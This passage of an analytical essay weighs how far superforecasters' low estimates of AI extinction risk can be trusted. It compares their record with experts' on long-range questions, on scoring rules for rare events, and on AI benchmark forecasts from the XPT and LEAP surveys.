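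That 6% is twice the 3% chance of extinction by 2200 that the XPT's superforecasters gave on the same condition, but the 6% also covers futures in which humans survive with much worse prospects.

The superforecasters' 40% for AGI by 2070 is also hard to reconcile with their 80% for APS systems by the same year. Carlsmith points out that the definitions differ, so the numbers don't contradict each other, but he isn't sure the difference justifies such a large gap. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, which is less than most people mean by AGI. Forecasters who pictured fairly limited systems when judging the first premise would naturally doubt the fifth, that such systems could take over the world.

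Superforecasters have since become more willing to predict serious harm from AI in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. But such an event could involve as few as 50 deaths, so someone can expect one and still think the fifth premise is very unlikely.

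## Does skill at short-range forecasting carry over to rare, distant events?

Superforecasters earned the name on questions that mostly closed within one to six months. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to long-range forecasts, or to events unlike those they have forecast before. The XPT's question about human extinction from AI combines all three difficulties, since it covers nearly eighty years and the event would be unprecedented.

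### Superforecasters against experts

Superforecasters have a very good record at short range. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, reports that the Good Judgment Project beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were also more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so their advantage doesn't disappear as soon as questions get more distant.

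But the ordinary forecasters were other volunteers, whereas the dispute over AI is about whether good generalists can correct people who know the subject. The usual evidence that they can is a claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported, citing a participant in the project, that top forecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst with access to secret intercepts. Seth Goldstein, who managed the IARPA programme, later compared the two groups properly on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence community's prediction market, in which analysts traded on outcomes and the prices served as probabilities.

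The winning forecasts relied on both superforecasters and the Good Judgment Project's statistical techniques for combining many people's forecasts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Misha Yagudin and his colleagues at Arb, a research consultancy, wrote that they thought these techniques explained part of the advantage. When the project's volunteers traded in their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

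The first version of Arb's review described the winners as superforecasters. A commenter objected that the pool held thousands of regular forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters, and Arb changed the text. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, agree that no data compare superforecasters directly with the analysts, and they offer only an indirect comparison. The following year, a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts. So superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts' market too, but the two comparisons come from different years and different questions.

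It is also unclear how well that market represented expert opinion. Another commenter on Arb's review noted that analysts tend to specialise, and that someone who studies the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble. A 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was more accurate than intelligence agencies' usual written reports. It relied on five outside analysts to estimate the probabilities the reports implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, replied that the conclusion was premature. Each analyst's estimates from the reports were about as accurate as that analyst's own forecasts, so the study may have measured the analysts' accuracy more than the reports'.

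Arb found surprisingly few other studies. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters. That is a fair complaint, but those studies also can't show that superforecasters beat experts. The XPT did include superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they were about as accurate as the experts overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

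This evidence shows at most that good generalists usually match experts on short-range questions and sometimes beat them. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) reaches the same conclusion. That's impressive for people without specialist training, but it doesn't justify siding with them whenever they disagree with specialists. Arb thought specialist knowledge might matter more in a field as complex as machine learning, though with only 40% confidence.

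### Why old long-range forecasts teach so little

One way to find out whether any of this holds over decades is to check old forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in 2019, in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, because the foundation's grants depend on predictions about the distant future. He looked for evaluations of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, then commissioned a new one covering several hundred forecasts. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these evaluations.

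Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it's hard to say whether a chess computer would count. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted how many Americans would be 14 or over in 2000. The two sources available for checking it disagreed substantially, and one counted only people 15 or over.

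Even forecasts that can be marked right or wrong may be weak evidence of skill. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so we can't tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. There was usually no simple method, such as extending the existing trend, to compare their forecasts with. Without that comparison, a good record may only mean that the predictions were easy. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because the organisers of even the most prominent exercises Muehlhauser found seem never to have checked the answers.

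Muehlhauser thought that Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. But the Good Judgment Project's questions closed far too soon to test long-range forecasting, and by 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts in Tetlock's earlier study of experts had come due. People often cite that study for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years, and Tetlock repeated the claim in his 2015 book. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller decline than the claim had led him to expect. Most of the study's 25-year questions were due to resolve by 2022.

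### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scores forecasts that Tetlock had collected decades earlier. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years and back the declaration with at least one verifiable test. In 1997 he put a similar list to 34 people and also asked them 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. He chose subjects that change slowly but do sometimes change. Over 25 years, the answer turned out to be yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

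Participants counted as specialists if they said they had worked or published on the topic. Four of the 13 qualified on nuclear weapons in 1988, as did 11 of the 34 in 1997. Nine qualified on borders in 1997. The others were highly educated generalists. None of the participants were superforecasters, because Tetlock first selected those more than a decade later.

The table gives average Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. "No change" is the score of someone who forecasts 0% every time.

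| Years ahead | Nuclear: no change | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: specialists | Borders: no change | Borders: generalists | Borders: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone got worse with distance, but even at 25 years both groups beat a forecast of "no change" and a rule that always gave the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. This is evidence against the view that forecasting beyond a few years is impossible. On nuclear weapons, which method looked best depended on the horizon. At five years nobody beat "no change", and the generalists did slightly worse. At 25 years the error of "no change" was more than twice the specialists'.

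Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not border changes. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. Generalists gave 52% and 13%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has equally solid principles for predicting border changes.

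It is hard to say which of these AI risk resembles. Specialists may well know more about how capable AI systems will become and how hard they will be to control. But the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report disagreed with him mainly about what happens after a trillion-dollar disaster, which depends heavily on how governments and companies behave. If that part is more like the border questions, neither specialists nor generalists should expect much of an advantage.

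The study is also small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that its probability scale was flawed and its schedule rushed. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of 10%, and participants were told to round anything closer to 0% than to 10% down to zero, so 65% of all the answers were 0%. Only three countries changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the specialists' success at spotting new nuclear powers rests on three cases. Tetlock and colleagues also say that they chose easy questions from a calm period of history.

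They also found that most participants who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than a constant yearly risk would imply. At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance over five years becomes a 41% chance over 25 years, since $1-0.9^5 = 0.41$. The superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction don't show this mistake. At a constant rate, their 0.03% by 2050 would grow to only about 0.08% by 2100, but they gave 0.38%, so they must have expected the yearly risk to rise.

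### Expecting little change

Nuño Sempere, himself a forecaster, argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that even a forecaster who handles probabilities well over time may have learned the wrong lessons from short questions. People improve at forecasting by predicting, checking the result and adjusting, which they can do many times on questions that take a few months but hardly at all on questions that take decades. Short questions also reward some habits, such as expecting things to change more slowly than most people think. Forecasters may see that this intuition works without knowing where it came from, in which case they won't notice when they have moved to a kind of question where it fails.

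Sempere adds that technology has been comparatively stagnant in recent decades, so forecasters may have adapted to that as well. If AI ends the stagnation, those who adapted best would be the most surprised. He has some stake in this, because he belongs to Samotsvety, whose estimates of AI risk are much higher than the XPT superforecasters'. He mentions the difference himself, as a sign that the answer depends on which good short-term forecasters you ask.

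The argument gives a reason why superforecasters might be wrong, but doesn't show that they are. We also can't assume that the habit explains their 0.38% estimate, because the XPT's superforecasters thought AGI was likely by 2100 and so weren't predicting stagnation. If the habit affected them, it probably affected a later step in their reasoning, by making them expect humans to stay more or less in control after AGI.

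The best reply to Sempere is that expecting little change is often right over long periods too. Tetlock picked countries and borders where change seemed plausible, and after 25 years the answer was still no for 88% of the nuclear questions and 77% of the border questions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) found something similar when it tested simple models 10 and 25 years ahead. A random walk, which takes today's value as the best guess for any future date, was reasonably well calibrated for economic variables that drift and don't return to a fixed average. Outcomes fell within its predicted ranges about as often as they should.

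That result supports a narrower habit than the one Sempere worries about, though. A random walk predicts no particular direction, but its range of likely values widens as the forecast extends further ahead. Someone who forecast this way would keep the same central guess but be less sure of it for each further decade ahead. Extinction lies at the far edge of such a range, and a model can be right about most of the range but badly wrong about the edge.

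### Scoring very unlikely events

Sempere's second point is that always predicting no change can produce an excellent record until a change happens. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and two people forecast it annually for ten years. One always says 2%, which is exactly right, and the other always says 0%. The chance that no disaster happens in those ten years is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%.

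| What happens in ten years | Chance | Total Brier score, always 0% | Total Brier score, always 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 82% | 0 | 0.004 |
| One disaster | 17% | 1 | 0.964 |

The remaining 1% or so is the chance of more than one disaster. So four times out of five, the person who is wrong finishes the decade with a perfect score and beats the person who is right. A tournament that picked its best forecasters after a decade without a disaster would favour people who round small risks down to zero.

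Sempere says that such a disaster takes 50 years to arrive on average, and that by then the 2% forecaster will have the poorer record. That is true only until the disaster happens. If it happens in the fiftieth year, the 0% forecaster ends with a total of 1 and the 2% forecaster, who was right, comes out slightly ahead with 0.98. With a single disaster, the 0% forecaster would need 99 quiet years in total to draw level again.

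The record that makes someone a superforecaster is very weak evidence of whether they can tell a 2% risk from a 0.2% one, because the organisers of the IARPA tournament mostly avoided questions about such unlikely events, preferring those with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. Enough questions about rare events would help test this skill. If someone correctly gave 2% to each of fifty unrelated disasters every year, there would be a 64% chance of at least one happening in the first year, and they would soon outscore someone who gave 0% to all of them.

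For questions about rare events, Tetlock and colleagues propose using the logarithmic score instead, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite penalty, one who said 0.1% gets 6.9, and one who said 2% gets 3.9. The Brier penalties for the last two are 0.998 and 0.960. The logarithmic rule therefore penalizes a dismissive forecaster much more heavily, which should make people more careful about very small probabilities. But when no disaster occurs, which is the usual outcome, the lower forecast still scores better.

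The 1997 participants also forecast nuclear war, which illustrates the problem. The proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated the scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war before 2007. That one event would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists the worse Brier score (0.85 against 0.73) with no change in anyone's forecasts.

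They also point out that nobody can go back and find the true risk. It could have been 5% a year, which would have left about a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a war. Avoiding war would then have been lucky, but luck like that is common. The risk could also have been a billion times smaller.

With AI extinction there is even less to learn from the outcome. Surviving until 2100 has a probability of 99.62% according to the median superforecaster and 97% according to the median AI expert in the XPT. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

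$$\frac{0.9962}{0.97} \approx 1.03.$$

If humanity survived to 2100, someone who had thought the two extinction forecasts equally likely to be right would move from 50% to 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters. Humanity would need to survive about 86 such centuries, each with the same risk, for the evidence to favour the superforecasters by ten to one. Extinction would favour the experts by nearly eight to one, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence. The forecasts for an AI catastrophe were 2.13% and 12%, so a century without one would favour the superforecasters slightly more, by a ratio of 1.11.

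Humanity's survival since 2022 is little evidence for the low forecasts, because people who gave high ones also expected humanity to survive this long. For now, outcomes can help us judge between the forecasts only through events that the two sides expect at different rates, such as progress in AI or smaller disasters.

### Nobody else has a long-range record

Even if superforecasters have no record on distant events, Sempere thinks their estimates deserve some weight. After listing the difficulties, he concludes that forecasting "does OK" compared with the other ways people have tried to foresee the dangers of AI, such as books on superintelligence, detailed reports and online discussion. He points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worried about AI for longer than almost anyone, didn't foresee the rise of large language models. He thinks describing scenarios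 instead of estimating probabilities could be worse, because a scenario assumes even more about the future and may give no warning when all of its assumptions are wrong.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, suggests it is reasonable to start by expecting people who forecast well over short periods to do well over long ones, and then adjust for the differences, because there is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another. Relying on short-term records is probably unavoidable to some extent, according to *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, because few people get the chance to build long-term ones. Tetlock and colleagues describe a similar defence, that giving top forecasters no weight at all would require certainty that the future will differ so sharply from the past that nothing they learned still applies.

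However, the lack of long-range records doesn't by itself favour superforecasters over AI specialists, who have no such records either. In the XPT, short-run accuracy did not correlate with estimates of long-run risk. The best retrospective evidence on individual forecasters that Sempere cites is the writer Dan Luu's review of people who made predictions about technology. Luu found that the more accurate ones knew their subject deeply and habitually learned from past mistakes, while the poor ones applied a few big ideas to everything. The first description could fit specialists who understand machine learning, and the second could fit people who think that a single argument about superintelligence settles the matter. Luu's predictors weren't giving probabilities in a tournament, so his findings can't be compared directly with Tetlock's.

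Collecting more long-range forecasts would help us judge forecasters' skill less than one might expect, because such forecasts tend to fail together. Rethink Priorities gives the example of forecasts made in 2015, many of which the pandemic would have upset whatever their topic. A panel's answers to hundreds of questions about 2050 could depend on only a handful of separate predictions about economic growth, technology and peace between the major powers.

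## How well have superforecasters predicted AI progress?

Many forecasts about AI progress can already be checked. Superforecasters have mostly underestimated that progress, and in the XPT they expected less of it than the specialists did. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's forecasts on the 38 questions it could answer by then. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests. Three concerned benchmarks: MATH (problems from mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

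The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups were surprised, and the superforecasters were more surprised every time. The last column shows roughly how strongly each result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The ratios would multiply to about 65 to one if the four results were independent, but the same general improvement in language models lies behind all of them. Counting them as one surprise gives a ratio of two or three to one, which is modest but much more than the 1.03 that a century of human survival would give.

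Superforecasters and experts had expected similar test scores by 2030, so they disagreed mostly about how soon AI would reach them, and the experts' predictions of the timing were more accurate.

### Why the experts came closer

The superforecasters' mistake is easiest to see on the MATH benchmark. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the tournament's forecasts with those on Metaculus and with Steinhardt's own. Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, had been commissioning forecasts of MATH and other benchmarks since 2021. In their first forecasts, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. That same month, the model Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%, and by June 2023 the record was 69.6%.

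The superforecasters had raised their forecasts by the time the tournament closed, but not by enough. In August 2023, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast, and a 50% chance for MMLU. They gave 15% and 30% chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile forecasts, also well above the roughly 5% expected if the forecasts were well calibrated.

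The group underestimated AI progress even though some participants had anticipated this mistake. One noted that forecasters in Steinhardt's earlier contest had predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH when the result was 50.3%, and took this as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

Part of the experts' advantage may have come from hearing about results early. Steinhardt suggests that they might have heard about Minerva before the first deadline. A participant who replied to him said he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Early access to results helps with forecasting next year's test scores, but much less with judging whether AI will kill everyone by 2100.

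The evidence favours specialists who make careful forecasts, and doesn't show that AI researchers in general expected this progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, repeats an earlier judgement that experts had underestimated progress even more than forecasters had. Steinhardt held that view in 2022, based on informal conversations with colleagues, but reversed it a year later when he could compare formal forecasts. He thought the experts in the tournament might have done better because they were the kind of people who volunteer to forecast, or because they had tried harder with some money at stake.

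### The other subjects

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

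The superforecasters' forecasts of climate technology were closer than the experts', which probably offset some of their worse results on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

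The superforecasters therefore expected less technological change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on climate. This difference from the experts fits Sempere's suspicion that short-range questions teach forecasters to expect little change. But the superforecasters also expected too much from climate technology, so a general habit of doubting change can't fully explain why they underestimated AI.

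Neither group's members did better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI says these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

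The median's good result is relevant to the 0.38% forecast, which is also a median. The tie with trend extrapolation is harder to apply, because there is no trend in human extinctions to extend. Forecasters have to answer that question using judgement that goes beyond extending trends, and these 38 questions give little evidence that they have much of it.

### Accuracy and estimates of risk

Correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were close to zero for every risk FRI checked, and none was statistically significant.

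The more accurate participants gave neither lower nor higher estimates than the others, so their accuracy is not a good reason to trust or distrust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate. This weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters over AI specialists more than the case against it, because the case for deferring relies on the superforecasters' record. On the questions where FRI has scored both groups, they tied overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI. The superforecasters' remaining advantage is their older record on geopolitics, which was always the least relevant part of the comparison.

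The near-zero correlation is weak evidence, though, because the test may be too imprecise to detect a real connection. Scores on 38 questions reflect luck as well as skill. If, for example, only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, the observed correlation would be half the true one, since the square root of a quarter is a half. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would then show up as about 0.15, which is right at the edge of statistical significance even if FRI had scores for all 169 participants.

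The accuracy score also covers every subject and gives no special weight to AI. Someone who predicted the Olympiad result but thought hydrogen would be cheap could finish in the middle of the ranking. A correlation between accuracy on AI questions and AI risk estimates would be more useful, but very noisy because so few AI questions have resolved.

More XPT questions come due in 2030. The most informative one for this dispute is whether Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one (99% divided by 91%). The 9% comes from only five experts, so even a yes would vindicate very few forecasters.

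### Forecasts since 2025

FRI now regularly collects AI forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP aims to track what experts, superforecasters and the general public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. The panel began in mid-2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists, including 20 from five leading AI companies. FRI chose them for their standing in these fields, whereas the XPT's experts had volunteered for a tournament on existential risk.

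Some of LEAP's numbers are easy to misread, because FRI often asks panellists what their fellow panellists will conclude. The average expert predicted that in 2030, 23% of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of the state of AI. FRI first published this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It changed the wording after readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, since a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

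The early forecasts were too low again. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts and superforecasters to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI wrote that the median expert seemed to be "substantially underestimating" progress. Superforecasters disagreed a lot among themselves, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

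That jump is smaller than it looks. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the test had 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, but between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added two to the total. The median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so it was too low by about three.

In spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. FRI ran another survey from 20 April to 11 May and asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median superforecaster expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours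 and 6 minutes, so one release had covered most of the expected increase with nearly eight months left in the year.

The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Going from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, and the horizon had just doubled during the survey, so both dates look late unless progress slows a lot.

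In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI and has been on the LEAP panel since August 2025, scored 18 months of forecasts in late October. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, which was higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September.

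Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had already argued in public that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he counts his own forecasts among the failures, and his list agrees with FRI's. It also shows that AI researchers have missed as badly as anyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was around 2054. Todd thinks AI probably solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to validate the proof.

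Some groups have forecast AI benchmarks reasonably well, though their larger errors were still underestimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a separate survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. The same group was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. On OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, it forecast 60% and the result was 72.6%. Forecasts that were too high came mainly from the heads of AI companies. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen.

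### Dates for AGI

In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked about AGI. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

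These years assume that AGI arrives, so they are earlier than the unconditional forecasts would be. An 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2047 if it comes at all imply a 40% chance by 2047. The experts also gave a conditional 75% chance by 2065, so their unconditional chance reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s.

In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that by 2050 Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100. The LEAP panel's superforecasters are a different group and answered a different question, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that superforecasters' probability of AGI by the middle of the century has about doubled, while their probability for the end of the century has hardly changed.

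FRI got a cleaner comparison by asking some of the same people the same question twice. Panellists placed AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which closed roughly half the gap. Most panellists (74%) stayed within one point of their first forecast, though, and only 15% went up by more than a point.

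Forecasters who keep revising their estimates in the same direction are probably still updating too slowly. Under the averaging rule Carlsmith used, someone who expects the superforecasters to keep shortening their timelines should already have shorter timelines than theirs.

### AI as a forecaster

Superforecasters have also predicted when AI will forecast better than they do. FRI runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters on forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median predictions from a LEAP survey published in February 2026. Superforecasters expected AI to beat superforecasters on the benchmark by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033.

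By July 2026, the best AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, built by Cassi AI, had overtaken the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction platforms. Superforecasters had still been well ahead on those questions in February.

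Good Judgment had already raised several objections to the benchmark. The superforecasters answered questions in a single round in 2024, so FRI has to adjust for the difficulty of questions they never saw. Many questions are about topics such as financial data, where quick access to numbers helps more than judgement. And when many systems compete every two weeks, one may come out ahead by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but FRI accepts that the old baseline is a problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

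A Metaculus contest avoids the problem of old answers by having humans and AI systems compete head to head. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

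Since AI has drawn level but hasn't clearly won, the superforecasters' date of 2028 could still be right. They were closer than the experts on both this question and time horizons, which suggests that their worst errors came before they were following AI closely.

### What this implies for estimates of risk

Superforecasters were wrong about how fast AI would improve, but correcting that error would not directly raise their risk estimates by much. The median sceptic in the 2023 study already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Raising that to 100% would multiply the sceptic's risk estimate by at most 1.11, from 0.12% to 0.13%. The estimate was low because of what sceptics expected to happen once such AI existed.

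Earlier arrival matters a little more, because it leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction, if AGI came by 2070, at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The increase is two percentage points over a century, or about 0.02 points a year. If AGI arrived in 2035 instead of 2065, thirty more years at that rate would raise their 1% to 1.6%. This assumes every year carries the same risk, which someone who worries about a rushed transition wouldn't accept.

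High scores on tests such as Olympiad problems also aren't enough for a catastrophe, which would require that people give AI systems real power, that the systems misuse it, and that nobody stops them in time. None of the resolved questions tests forecasts of those steps. The nearest evidence is about AI's effects on the economy, where the forecasters have done well. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is only slight evidence in the superforecasters' favor, because Todd made the same prediction despite expecting much faster AI progress than they did.

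The superforecasters treat AI's abilities and its dangers as separate questions. In the spring 2026 survey, after they had raised their estimates of AI's impact, 69.8% of them expected its effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

However, the misses still matter. Random errors would have made some forecasts too high, but all four in the XPT were too low. So were most of LEAP's early forecasts, even though FRI had published the XPT results two months before it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro. The forecasters seem to have had a mistaken picture of how AI develops, and the same picture could be behind their estimates of risk.

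The most likely place for it is the step in Carlsmith's argument from a trillion-dollar disaster to a permanent loss of control, where the superforecasters' 5% depended on change being gradual. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes a related point, that underestimating AI raises the risk by cutting the time in which institutions can prepare. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that change will be too fast for people to respond, a 40% chance of losing control in that case and a 1% chance otherwise. Her estimate for the step is

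$$0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 4.9\%.$$

If the misses persuade her that the chance of such fast change is 30%, her estimate for the step rises to 12.7%. Her overall estimate would rise by the same factor, about 2.6, so 1% would become 2.6%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how an error about speed could matter even for someone who never doubted that powerful AI was possible.

How much she should change her estimate depends on whether AI progress has been sudden or just fast. Todd says many of his forecasts were too low because he hadn't expected the faster trend that began in 2024 to continue, and because he misread what steady progress looks like on a test. Rises from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20% are both doublings, so scores can seem to leap when the underlying rate hasn't changed. If he is right, forecasters missed a steep but steady trend, which is weaker evidence for a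 sudden takeover than a real jump would be. Governments would still have less time than the superforecasters of 2022 expected.

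## Do newer and differently chosen panels give the same low numbers?

If superforecasters gave low estimates in 2022 mainly because they expected slow progress in AI, their estimates should have risen since then. They have risen only a little. FRI asked its LEAP panel the question in the panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Panellists estimated the probability of a catastrophe from any source and of one directly caused by AI. The XPT's definition was almost identical, so the catastrophe forecasts are comparable. FRI's summary of the 2026 survey contains no forecast of extinction, so it gives no newer figure to compare directly with the 0.38%.

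The 2026 medians below come from Insider.gr's republication of a Bloomberg article.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

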